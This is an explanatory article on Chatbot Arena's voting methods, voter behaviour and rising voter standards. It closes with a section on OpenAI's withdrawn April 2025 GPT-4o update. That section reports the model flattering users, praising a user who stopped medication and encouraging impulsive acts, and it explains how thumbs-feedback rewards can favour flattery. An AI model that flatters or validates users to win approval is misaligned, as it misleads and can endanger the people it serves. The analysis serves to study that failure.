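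The larger Llama-3-70B had meanwhile risen to the top of the English ranking alongside much more expensive models. LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) found that it won at brainstorming and creative writing but lost at math, and that its win rate fell as prompts got harder. Its answers were friendlier than its rivals' and contained more exclamation points. These traits were slightly more common in the battles it won.

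In the same analysis, LMSYS tested whether a few heavy voters were deciding the results. Over the site's history, the median voter had voted once and the most active had voted 591 times. LMSYS calculated a win rate for each voter and averaged these rates, so that every voter counted equally. Llama-3-70B's win rate went from 54.1% to 54.3%, and that of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from 61.9% to 62.1%, so heavy voters had almost no effect on these two models' results.

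A separate test looks for people who vote carelessly or in bad faith. Each vote gets a number p, the share of earlier votes on the same pair that favored the second model at least as strongly. The software then adds up a total for each person:

M = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … )

If only 10% of earlier voters preferred the second model, a new vote for it has a p of about 0.1 and adds 4.6 to the total. The software checks the total at five random points within a person's first 100 votes, which makes the test hard to plan around. It flags anyone whose total is too high to be plausibly due to chance. On the stricter of two settings, the limit after ten votes is about 35, which a person would reach with eight votes this unusual.

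Chiang and colleagues tried this on 25 ordinary users and 25 they had already identified as abnormal, for example because they had typed "hi" 100 times. The stricter setting caught 13 of the abnormal users and wrongly flagged one ordinary user. The looser setting caught 21 but wrongly flagged eight. Like Meta's filter for trolls, the test can flag people who vote in good faith but have unusual tastes. Arena's changelog lists a filter for voters with statistically anomalous patterns as added in September 2025.

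### Checking the crowd against experts

The founders also tested whether visitors' votes agreed with careful judgment. They randomly selected 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B, a much weaker model, and 160 between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Berkeley graduate students, whom the paper calls experts, judged the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. The students checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle. Visitors agreed with individual experts 73% to 83% of the time, and the founders concluded that the votes were of decent quality.

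Those figures are high partly because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the battles. The crowd preferred it to Llama-2-13B 81% of the time, and the first expert did so 89% of the time. Two judges with these preference rates would agree on about 75% of battles even if their choices were statistically independent (0.81 × 0.89 + 0.19 × 0.11). The last column of the table shows this expected agreement for each pair of judges, ignoring ties.

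| GPT-4-Turbo against | Judges | Agreed | Expected from win rates alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Crowd and expert 1 | 73% | 75% |
| | Crowd and expert 2 | 78% | 73% |
| | The two experts | 90% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Crowd and expert 1 | 74% | 67% |
| | Crowd and expert 2 | 83% | 71% |
| | The two experts | 79% | 76% |

Voters were clearly not clicking at random, because they would then have chosen GPT-4-Turbo half the time and agreed with the experts half the time. The crowd and the experts both recognized the stronger model, which matters most for a ranking. But there is only modest evidence that they agreed about which particular answers were better. In one of the four comparisons, they agreed slightly less often than their win rates alone would predict. A voter who always chose the longer or better formatted answer might have agreed with the experts about as often, if GPT-4-Turbo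 usually wrote that answer.

The experts also preferred GPT-4-Turbo more often than the crowd did in both pairings. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of this gap to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Because both pairings were lopsided, the study can't show how reliable votes are when two models are close, which is when their leaderboard order is most in doubt. The experts judged answers to questions visitors had chosen, so their agreement can't show whether people who never visit the site would ask similar questions or like the same answers.

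### Separating style from substance

By the summer of 2024, some users doubted the ranking. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model from OpenAI, ranked level with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many people found better in practice. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tested whether long, neatly formatted answers were winning votes regardless of their content.

The method, called style control, adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

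P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The β values are the models' strengths, as before. Each z measures how the two answers differ on one feature (length, headers, bold text or lists), and each γ measures how strongly that feature sways votes. The software estimates the β and γ values together from the same votes. If long answers tend to win whichever model writes them, the length term accounts for that advantage, so it doesn't raise the estimated strengths of the models that write long answers.

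The differences are relative. For length, z is based on

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

so that 40 words against 20 is a large difference and 520 against 500 a small one. The software then rescales the features to make their effects comparable.

Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, eight times that of lists (0.031). The coefficients for headers and bold text were lower still. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists also tend to be long.

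The correction moved several well-known models. Models with overlapping intervals share a rank.

| Model | Overall rank | With style control | Rank on hard prompts | With style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |

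The doubters were partly right, because GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, a small model from xAI, owed much of their position to the style features that LMSYS controlled for. The Claude models had been losing votes because of those features. The top of the table stayed the same after the adjustment, so style did not explain the whole ranking.

Style control can't fully separate form from content, though. A chatbot that works through a math problem step by step writes a longer answer and is also more likely to get it right. Because the regression measures length but not the quality of reasoning, it may attribute to length some of the wins that good reasoning earned. LMSYS acknowledged this and said it hoped to run randomized trials. A trial could show voters the same content at different lengths, which would isolate the effect of length much better.

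The correction also covers only the features chosen for it. The first version left out tone, although LMSYS had already noticed Llama 3's friendliness. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the correction to emoji and sentiment in April 2025. Arena has since applied the same technique to other distortions. In 2026 it began turning some ordinary one-on-one chats into battles, found that voters in them favored the answer on the left, and added a term to correct for this.

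Whether style is a distortion is partly a matter of opinion. People who find a bulleted answer easier to use have a real preference, and a ranking of what people like should count it, but someone choosing a model to write software or check contracts may want to discount it. Publishing both rankings lets readers choose. Neither ranking corrects for who voted, because each γ is an average over the voters, and another audience might care less about length or more about lists.

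### Votes as training data

A vote on Chatbot Arena records a prompt, two answers and a winner, the kind of data used to train a reward model. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) made public 33,000 conversations from more than 13,000 users, each with the full text, the models' names, the vote and an anonymous user ID. It listed better training through RLHF among the possible uses. Preference data was expensive, and LMSYS cited an outside estimate that Meta had spent about $8 million on it for Llama 2 without releasing it. The new dataset was free. Because it contained offensive conversations, LMSYS warned developers not to train chatbots on it without filtering.

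Under its May 2024 policy, LMSYS planned to publish 20% of its votes periodically, and held back the rest so that developers could not tune their models to the whole test. A company could ask for early access to the part of the 20% that included its own model's answers. It could also test an unreleased model under a false name and receive its score privately, along with up to 20% of the votes. By April 2025 the site had released 1.5 million prompts and 200,000 votes to the public, according to LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* (2025).

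Sharing votes helps developers learn from real users, but the same audience then both trains the models and grades them. A company that trains on these votes learns what the site's visitors like, and its score there should rise. Other people benefit only as far as they share the visitors' tastes. Singh, Nan and colleagues later found that training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on Arena-Hard, an automatic test built from the site's prompts. Arena replied that a language model judges that test and that the experiment involved no human votes. The experiment therefore did not measure the size of the advantage among human voters.

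## Who votes on Chatbot Arena, and how their standards changed

Chatbot Arena has published very little about the people who vote on it. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from their prompts and an anonymized log of votes. These records are good evidence of how voters behaved but contain little information about who they were.

### What the company has said about its voters

The company describes its users broadly. LMArena's *FAQ* refers to a "diverse global community" of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. Arena's current website describes "tens of millions of builders, researchers, and creative professionals", but the same page invites people to join a community of over 5 million. Arena doesn't explain the difference between the two numbers or give the size of any group.

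In Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision* (2026), a podcast interview from late 2025, co-founder Anastasios Angelopoulos said that 25% of the people on the platform "do software for a living". When the host asked how he knew, he said the company either surveys users or analyzes their prompts, and he warned that surveys suffer from response bias. He didn't say which method produced the 25%, and Latent Space's written summary repeats the number without a source. Prompts can mislead too, since a student and a professional may ask for the same Python script.

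If the figure is roughly right, software workers are far more common on the site than in the general population. Their share of the votes could be higher or lower than 25%, depending on how often they vote.

Evidence on gender is even weaker. Dataku's *LMSYS Chatbot Arena has 200K votes* (2023), an unsigned blog post, estimates that over 80% of users are male but gives no source or method. The vote count in its title is also hard to reconcile with LMSYS's own counts, which were about 53,000 votes from 19,000 network addresses three months after the launch and about 240,000 votes as late as January 2024. There seems to be no traceable estimate of the voters' gender, ages, education, countries or reasons for visiting.

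### Languages and topics

Prompts are better evidence than these descriptions, because everyone who votes has to write one. Chiang and colleagues found that, by January 2024, 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, with every other language below 2%. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, most of them from 2024. English accounted for 57%, Chinese for 11% and Russian for 9%. LMArena (2025) put English at slightly more than half for the early summer of 2025. The samples differ, but the audience became more international during 2024, so rankings from January and August of that year reflect somewhat different groups of people.

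The visitors also ask more technical questions than ordinary chatbot users do. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) sorted the site's English battles into the categories that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT conversations. The largest topics were information seeking, writing and practical guidance, broadly as on ChatGPT. But math and coding made up 25% of battles in summer 2024, compared with 12% of ChatGPT conversations that year. In 2025 the shares were 17% and 5%.

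The prompts may also have become harder. LMArena classed about a third of its 2025 prompts as hard, compared with about a fifth in the spring of 2024. But the company had changed the language model it used to sort prompts, so the two figures may not be comparable.

This mix affects results because voters' preferences depend on the kind of request. Caoui found that complex wording tended to win votes on math and coding questions and to lose them on most requests for practical advice. When he estimated how much consumers gain from better chatbots, he therefore reweighted the prompts to match those on ChatGPT. The reweighting doesn't correct for differences between the people who use the two sites. Caoui describes Arena voters, without citing a source, as researchers, engineers and early adopters, who may notice small differences that other people would miss. He also found that voters' tastes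 differ mainly over style, such as length, tone and formatting, so a change of audience could matter most for models with a distinctive style.

Visitors may also behave differently on a voting site than they would elsewhere. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on a similar site run by the French government, warns that people may come to experiment, writing short, simple prompts to test the models instead of doing real work. The trick questions that spread on Chatbot Arena whenever a new model came out fit this description.

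### Heavy voters and careless votes

The vote log that LMSYS released in August 2024 contains 1.8 million battles and 491,867 voter identifiers. LMSYS derived each identifier from a network address, so everyone in an office may share one, and somebody who votes at home and at work has two.

Participation is very uneven. Chen and colleagues found that, on pairs of models that did not change, the most active 1% of identifiers accounted for 22% of the votes. They averaged about 69 votes each, while the rest averaged 2.5. Only 6% of identifiers appear in the log over a month or longer, but they account for 29% of the votes.

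Nobody outside the company can repeat this analysis on the public data from 2025. LMArena lists a session ID but no voter ID among that release's fields, so a person who returns the next day looks like a new voter. One session contained 118 votes.

We also can't tell from the log how carefully people voted. Zhao, Rush and Goyal pointed out in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) that no study had described the incentives or behavior of the average user on such a site. Many may come for free access to expensive models and have no reason to vote carefully. The researchers called these users apathetic voters and tested how much damage their votes could do.

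Researchers took 55,000 published votes on 64 models, treated the resulting ranking as correct, and replaced some of the votes with random ones. They then checked the ranks of three models.

| Model | Original rank | 1% random votes | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

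With 10% random votes, two of the three models moved five places, one up and one down. A little algebra helps to explain this. If a share s of voters choose at random, a model that deserves to win a fraction w of its battles will win

(1 − s)w + s/2

When s is 10%, a 100-point lead shrinks to about 90 points. If the models meet equally often, random votes pull every win rate toward one half but don't change the order on average. The changes in rank come mostly from chance, which matters most when models have similar scores and few votes. Llama-2-13b-chat dropped two places with 5% random votes and rose five with 10%, which also looks like chance. Random clicking should do less damage on a leaderboard with millions of votes than in this test. Deliberately false votes are more dangerous because they all push in the same direction.

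Zhao and colleagues could not estimate the real share of apathetic voters, and careless votes are hard to tell from sincere but unusual ones. To show this, they asked four computer science undergraduates interested in language technology to judge answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had unlimited time and could ask for clarification. They rated the answers on thesis, organization, reasoning, range of perspectives and writing style.

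Their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Four students are a small sample, but they had far more guidance than visitors to Chatbot Arena get. Zhao and colleagues suggested asking voters for reasons and comparing the overall model rankings implied by each person's votes, instead of filtering out single votes that disagree. These rankings should agree better than single votes do, but comparing them works only for people who vote often, and most visitors don't.

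### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Users often complain that a chatbot has gotten worse. The company may have changed the model, or the users may have come to expect more. Chen and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by studying only votes on models that stayed the same. They used 33 dated versions that companies offer as fixed, such as GPT-4 from June 2023, and 73 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. They left out 23 models whose names can refer to different versions over time. The remaining battles cover 2,231 different pairs of models.

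The main measure is how often people pressed "both are bad". The researchers assume that each voter has a threshold r, the quality an answer must reach to be acceptable. If the voter sees the two answers as having qualities q_A and q_B, the voter rejects both when

max(q_A, q_B) < r

For the same two models, rejections become more common if voters raise their threshold, if they read more closely and notice more flaws, or if the answers get worse for some outside reason, such as harder prompts. Chen and colleagues call voters "pickier" in either of the first two cases, and the votes don't show which of the two happened.

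The overall share of "both are bad" votes is a poor guide to how voters' standards have changed, because the site keeps adding better models. Suppose voters reject both answers 25% of the time for a weak pair of models and 10% of the time for a strong pair, and the weak pair gets 80% of the votes. The overall share is then 22%. Now suppose voters become harsher, and the two rates rise to 30% and 15%. If the strong pair now gets 70% of the votes, the overall share still falls to 19.5%.

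To avoid this problem, the researchers compared each pair only with itself at different times. This method is called fixed effects:

chance of "both are bad" = α_pair + β × months since May 2023

Each pair of models has its own α, which accounts for everything about them that doesn't change over time, including how good they are. The software estimates a single β for all pairs, which is the average monthly change in verdicts on the same two models.

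The estimated increase in the share of "both are bad" votes is 1.71 percentage points a month, with a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 2.1. The share averaged 17.1%. For 2024 alone, the estimate is 1.91 points. A simpler comparison gives a similar rate. Among the fourteen pairs with at least 50 votes in both May to October 2023 and February to August 2024, the share rose for every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall, or about 1.5 points a month.

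By August 2024, the estimated share for the same pair was 17.8 points higher than in May 2023. That total is less certain than the monthly trend because few pairs stayed on the site that long. Voters cast 92% of these votes in 2024, and the typical vote went to a pair that was on the site for about two months, so the total had to be estimated by linking many short, overlapping histories. Among pairs that lasted at least six months, mostly older open models, the share rose more slowly, by 1.10 points a month.

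Across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes hardly changed over the period, going from 19.4% to 20.6%, even though the models improved a lot. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. The share stayed roughly level because voters became harsher as the answers got better.

### The stronger model kept winning

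Between January and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points, while ordinary ties stayed level. When voters did choose a winner, they favored the stronger model about as often as before, and its share of decisive votes showed no trend (0.00 points a month). Voters can compare two answers on the screen without a remembered standard, so a shift in that standard should affect the comparison much less than it affects "both are bad" votes.

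In the site's first months in 2023, when it had few votes and models, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points. From December 2023 it stayed between 4 and 6 points below its starting level. The finding that the comparison was stable therefore applies mainly to 2024. It is also an average over many pairs, so changes in opposite directions could cancel out.

The flat trend helps to rule out growing carelessness as the explanation, because random clicking would pull the stronger model's share toward 50%. The data can't exclude a fall of up to 1.9 points during 2024, which would be consistent with random clickers making up an extra 11% or so of decisive votes. But if they pressed the four buttons equally often, they would add only about one point to the share of "both are bad" votes. It is harder to rule out that some visitors press "both are bad" without reading, just to see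 the models' names, because their votes look the same in the log as those of strict judges.

Harsher voting can shrink the rating gaps between models even if their order stays the same. In their own ratings, Chen and colleagues count "both are bad" as half a win for each side, like a tie. If the stronger model wins two thirds of the votes that pick a winner, and those votes fall from 64% to 50% of the total, its lead drops from about 75 points to 58, even though its share of those votes hasn't changed.

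### The same voters and new arrivals

An online product's ratings often fall over time because later customers differ from the early enthusiasts. The same could have happened here, especially as the site's audience became more international. To test this, Chen and colleagues gave a baseline to each voter as well as to each pair, using the 24,508 identifiers that appeared over at least a month.

The change in audience can't fully explain the rise in "both are bad" votes, because their share also rose within the same identifier, by 1.90 points a month. In the strictest comparison, which used 11,642 votes where the same identifier judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points. With so few votes, the 95% interval is wide, from about 1.0 to 3.6.

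Later newcomers were harsher too. The researchers compared the first recorded votes of identifiers that arrived at different times and judged the same pair. Each month of later arrival added 1.25 points to the chance of rejecting both answers. A newcomer in August 2024 was 11.6 points more likely to reject both than one in May 2023. Newcomers had no earlier recorded votes on the site, so practice there can't easily explain the difference. Later arrivals may have come to expect more after using other chatbots, or they may have been different kinds of people to begin with.

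The two results support each other, but both are somewhat weakened by their reliance on network addresses to identify visitors. A returning visitor whose address has changed looks like a newcomer, and different people may use a shared address in different months.

Within the same month, people who had already voted at least ten times were also 2.6 percentage points more likely to reject both answers. Chen and colleagues found no evidence that a single good answer made a voter's next verdict harsher. This test is close to a random experiment because the site chooses which models each visitor sees. If standards rose because people got used to better models, they rose gradually.

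### Other possible explanations

Changes in the prompts, models or website could have made answers look worse. The researchers repeated the calculation under different conditions, and the trend remained positive in all 28 versions. It was statistically significant in all but one, which used a small set of frequently repeated prompts.

| Votes used, or adjustment made | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
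|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the prompt's language, type, difficulty and length | 1.57 |
| Easy English prompts with a single exchange | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 |
| Open-weight models only | 2.12 |
| Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
| Within periods between major changes to the voting page | 2.61 |
| Within periods between any changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
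| Without the most active 1% of identifiers | 1.65 |
| Without the last week of data | 1.56 |

The most obvious rival explanation is that prompts became harder. The log includes LMSYS's seven tags for hard prompts, assigned by the same criteria for 2023 and 2024. Adjusting for these tags and other features barely changed the trend, which also appeared in each of the seven most common languages. But the log contains no text, and the measured features explain only about 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair. Chen and colleagues calculated that unmeasured differences, if related to time in the same way as the measured ones, would have to raise the explained share to 23% before the trend disappeared. That seems unlikely, but it can't be confirmed without the actual prompts.

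A model with a fixed version can still behave differently if its host changes its hidden instructions or limits the length of its answers. The researchers looked for such changes by measuring answer length, and only eight of the 40 models they checked passed as stable. The trend among pairs of those eight was slower than average but still clear. Answer length is a rough check, since a host could make answers worse without changing their length.

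To check whether changes to the website explained the trend, the team examined the public history of the voting page's code. Programmers changed it 56 times during the period, including eleven major changes. Allowing for a separate jump at every change lowered the trend to 1.03 points a month. The jumps at the major changes were no larger than those on arbitrary dates. In the last week of the period, traffic surged on August 7, 2024, and "both are bad" votes jumped by almost 9 points, possibly because a different crowd had arrived. Excluding that week lowers the trend only slightly.

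Together, these tests make a good case that the judges changed, but they reveal less about why. Chen and colleagues favor a psychological theory that people judge each new thing against an average of what they have experienced before, so better chatbots elsewhere make an old one look worse. But the log doesn't record which other chatbots people used. The average quality of models on the site also rose almost in a straight line with time, so the researchers could not separate its effect from that of anything else that grew over the same months. They propose an experiment that would show people stronger or weaker AI and then ask them to rate the same saved answers.

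### Correcting for the shift

Anyone who tracked the unchanged models one at a time would have reached the wrong conclusion. Of the 18 with enough votes, 17 had a significant rise in "both are bad" votes, as though almost all of them had deteriorated. Chen and colleagues used the other models as a reference to correct this:

1. Choose one model and set aside every pair that includes it.
2. Use the remaining pairs to estimate how much harsher voters were in each month.
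3. Subtract that amount from the verdicts on the chosen model's pairs, and see whether any trend remains.

Suppose voters reject both answers in 15% of a model's battles in March and 22% in July. If the share rose by 6 points for pairs without the model, only the remaining 1 point might reflect a change in the model itself. Across the 18 real models, this correction cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

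The correction works because the shift was common to nearly all the models, whatever its cause. It therefore can't identify the cause. If prompts had become harder for every model, the correction would have removed that effect too. A company that wants to know whether people are satisfied today should count their higher expectations rather than correct for them, so Chen and colleagues recommend publishing both the raw and corrected figures.

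Their data end in August 2024, and later figures don't show whether standards kept rising. In the English battles Caoui analyzed, the share of "both are bad" votes fell from 18.8% in the summer of 2024 to 11.4% in April to July 2025. Better models could explain that fall even if voters had become stricter. Only four models appear in both of his samples, too few for a useful repeat of the comparison of unchanged pairs.

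### What rising standards could mean for thumbs

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is also an absolute verdict, because the user judges one answer against a personal standard. Thumbs feedback can probably shift in the same way, but Chen and colleagues did not study it. The effect could be much larger or smaller, because people who use a chatbot every day know which product they are rating, may rarely try its rivals, and don't have to click at all.

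In the earlier example of click rates, 70% of users were satisfied but observed approval was 37%. If rising expectations reduced the satisfied share to 60% and the click rates stayed the same, observed approval would drop to 27%. A developer who saw this drop might look for a fault in the chatbot, even though it hadn't changed.

An A/B test largely avoids the problem, because both groups of users rate answers in the same weeks. Comparing this year's thumbs with last year's avoids it only if the developer keeps an old version running for a small, randomly chosen group as a reference. A reward model trained on several years of thumbs may also score an older answer higher than a newer one of equal quality, because users were easier to please when they rated the older one.

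## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered people. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs feedback and also relied on users' reactions in an A/B test when deciding to release it.

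OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, published on May 2, is longer and describes how OpenAI trains, tests and releases updates. Some details of what happened inside the company come from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025). They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously.

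### From release to rollback

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI begins sending the update to users. |
| Friday, April 25 | The release is complete. Chief executive Sam Altman announces that GPT-4o has a better personality. |
| Sunday, April 27 | After two days of watching usage and feedback, OpenAI decides that the behavior is unacceptable. Late that night it changes the system prompt. |
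| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts restoring an earlier version, which takes about 24 hours. |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Altman announces that all free users have the earlier version and that paying users should follow. OpenAI publishes its first account. |

The system prompt is a set of hidden instructions that a chatbot receives along with the user's messages. OpenAI could change it quickly because changing it doesn't require retraining the model. Replacing the model took longer because engineers had to keep the service stable.

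Some of the flattery was comical. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT said it had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions another user who made up a story about sacrificing three cows to save a toaster from a runaway trolley.

Other replies were more worrying. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technology officials, describes a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking the truth so clearly. Another user reported that after an hour of conversation, the chatbot insisted the user was a messenger from God. In its May account, OpenAI acknowledged that besides flattering users, the update had validated doubts, fueled anger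 and encouraged impulsive actions.

These examples come from screenshots and users' own reports, and people tend to share the most striking ones. They show what the model could do but not how often it did it, and neither of OpenAI's accounts gives a rate. The behavior clearly broke OpenAI's own rules. As Fortune pointed out, the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, already included a rule against flattering users or agreeing with them all the time.

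Sources disagree about which version OpenAI restored. DeepLearning.AI says it was from November 2024, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the Times describe a version from late March 2025, called GG inside the company. In its own posts, OpenAI calls it only an earlier or previous version. If the Times is right, the rollback did not remove the whole problem, because Altman wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to the Times, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in math, science and coding.

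### How an added reward can tip the balance

Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. For each update, it typically tested many small changes to the training process separately and then combined them.

Among other changes, the April update added a thumbs signal to the weighted mix of rewards used to train ChatGPT. OpenAI considered the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the company believes that the update's changes together weakened the influence of its "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not explain what the primary signal measures, how it turned thumbs into scores, how much weight the thumbs signal received, or which users had clicked.

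An invented example shows how the primary signal can lose influence even if nobody changes it. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can give a blunt answer or a flattering one. The blunt answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on thumbs. The flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and thumbs have a weight of w, the totals are

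blunt = 1.0 + 0.2w

flattering = 0.6 + 0.9w

The flattering answer wins when 0.7w is greater than 0.4, or when w is above about 0.57. Just above that threshold, the primary signal still carries nearly two thirds of the total weight, but the flattering answer wins because the two answers differ by 0.7 on thumbs and by only 0.4 on the primary signal. A signal with a small weight can therefore decide the outcome when the answers differ more on it than on the other signals.

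In practice, training changes how often a model gives each kind of answer instead of switching from one to the other. As with InstructGPT, developers often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If training finds the best possible balance between reward and penalty, then

flattering-to-blunt ratio after training = ratio before × e^((flattering total − blunt total)/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The table assumes that the model starts by giving the two answers equally often and that β is 0.1. OpenAI has not published its own settings for this update, so only the pattern matters.

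| Weight on thumbs | Blunt total | Flattering total | Flattering share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 1.06 | 0.87 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 38% |
| 0.6 | 1.12 | 1.14 | 55% |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 95% |

The same arithmetic helps explain how changes that seemed harmless separately could cause problems together. Suppose engineers add two signals, each with a weight of 0.3, that favor flattery as strongly as thumbs feedback does here. Either signal alone produces flattery 13% of the time. Together they act like one signal with a weight of 0.6 and produce it 55% of the time, so a team that tested them one at a time would miss most of the effect.

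This example matches OpenAI's account only in its general structure. The company did not describe the other changes, such as better memory and fresher data, as reward signals, and they may have worked in other ways. For instance, a chatbot that can draw on earlier conversations has more information about what a particular person would like to hear.

### The decision to release it

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests of skills such as math, coding and conversation. It also runs safety tests, which at the time focused mostly on harm by malicious users. Experienced staff talk with the new model to see whether anything seems wrong, a step the company calls a "vibe check". Finally, a small share of users try the model in an A/B test. The April update did well on the automated tests, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy.

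According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many candidate versions and gave a handful of them to some users. A version called HH won. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH felt off, was too eager to keep conversations going, and praised users in exaggerated language.

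In its May account, OpenAI acknowledged that some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off. The company weighed their subjective doubts against positive results from tests and users, and decided to launch. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI and its employees gave different accounts of how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review, but the employees' account suggests that people at OpenAI had identified the problem more clearly than the company implied. Researchers had published evidence years earlier that human ratings can reward agreement, so the general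 risk was already known.

User feedback influenced the update twice. Training made the model more likely to produce answers that earn a thumbs-up, and the A/B test then checked whether users liked those answers. A good test result confirms that the training achieved its goal but can't show whether the goal was a good one, because if users approve of flattery during training, they will probably approve of it in the test too. The expert testers were a more independent check because they judged the model against the Model Spec as well as their own taste.

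A/B tests provide some new information because they involve fresh conversations and measure side-by-side choices and usage patterns as well as thumbs. But if a flattering model also makes people more likely to return, it will score well on all of these measures. That appears to have happened with HH, which did well on both daily return and preference.

This also complicates OpenAI's first explanation, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. The company promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A simple way to estimate that is to count how many people come back, but HH had passed a test of that kind. The test may have been too short for people to tire of the praise, or many people might have kept coming back to a flattering chatbot for months.

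The A/B test and the public reaction gave opposite results within days, though both came from users. The test participants may have seen only a few flattering replies each, and flattery becomes less enjoyable with repetition. The people who complained online had chosen to speak up, and the Times describes them as OpenAI's "most vocal users". They may have been more experienced with chatbots or more sensitive to flattery than most. Outsiders know too little about the test participants to tell which group was closer to the average user. But the complaints included examples of dangerous advice, which were a good reason to withdraw the update even if most people liked it.

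### How much the thumbs contributed

In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI wrote that several changes, when combined, may each have played a part in making GPT-4o sycophantic. It added that user feedback can sometimes favor agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Many who later described the case were less cautious, writing that thumbs feedback made GPT-4o sycophantic.

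Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite about the cause. They report that teams at OpenAI examined what went into HH and found that the problem came from giving too much weight in training to conversations users liked. Joanne Jang, who led Model Behavior, similarly said that OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated user feedback. But neither the Times nor OpenAI describes an experiment that tested this explanation.

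The system prompt may also have contributed. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the update had launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects. OpenAI's emergency change to the prompt removed much of the harm before the old model returned. That improvement supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because new instructions can also suppress a habit that came from training.

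The thumbs signal may not have been entirely new, and the April change may have been a new way of using existing data. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using thumbs feedback this way for the first time, since it had been collecting it for years. In its first account, OpenAI described thumbs feedback as a regular part of how it shapes its models.

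OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on other kinds of user feedback before. The Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes a method that staff called LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization", which used the side-by-side comparisons that ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but an anonymous version that OpenAI put on Chatbot Arena did far better than expected. GPT-4o later brought so many people back to ChatGPT each day that one person who worked on it called the increase a "wow" bump.

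That success led engineers to keep using these signals in later updates, even though some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe. If GPT-4o was already sycophantic by March, the thumbs signal added in April can't have been the only cause. The side-by-side choices may have been making the model more sycophantic for months.

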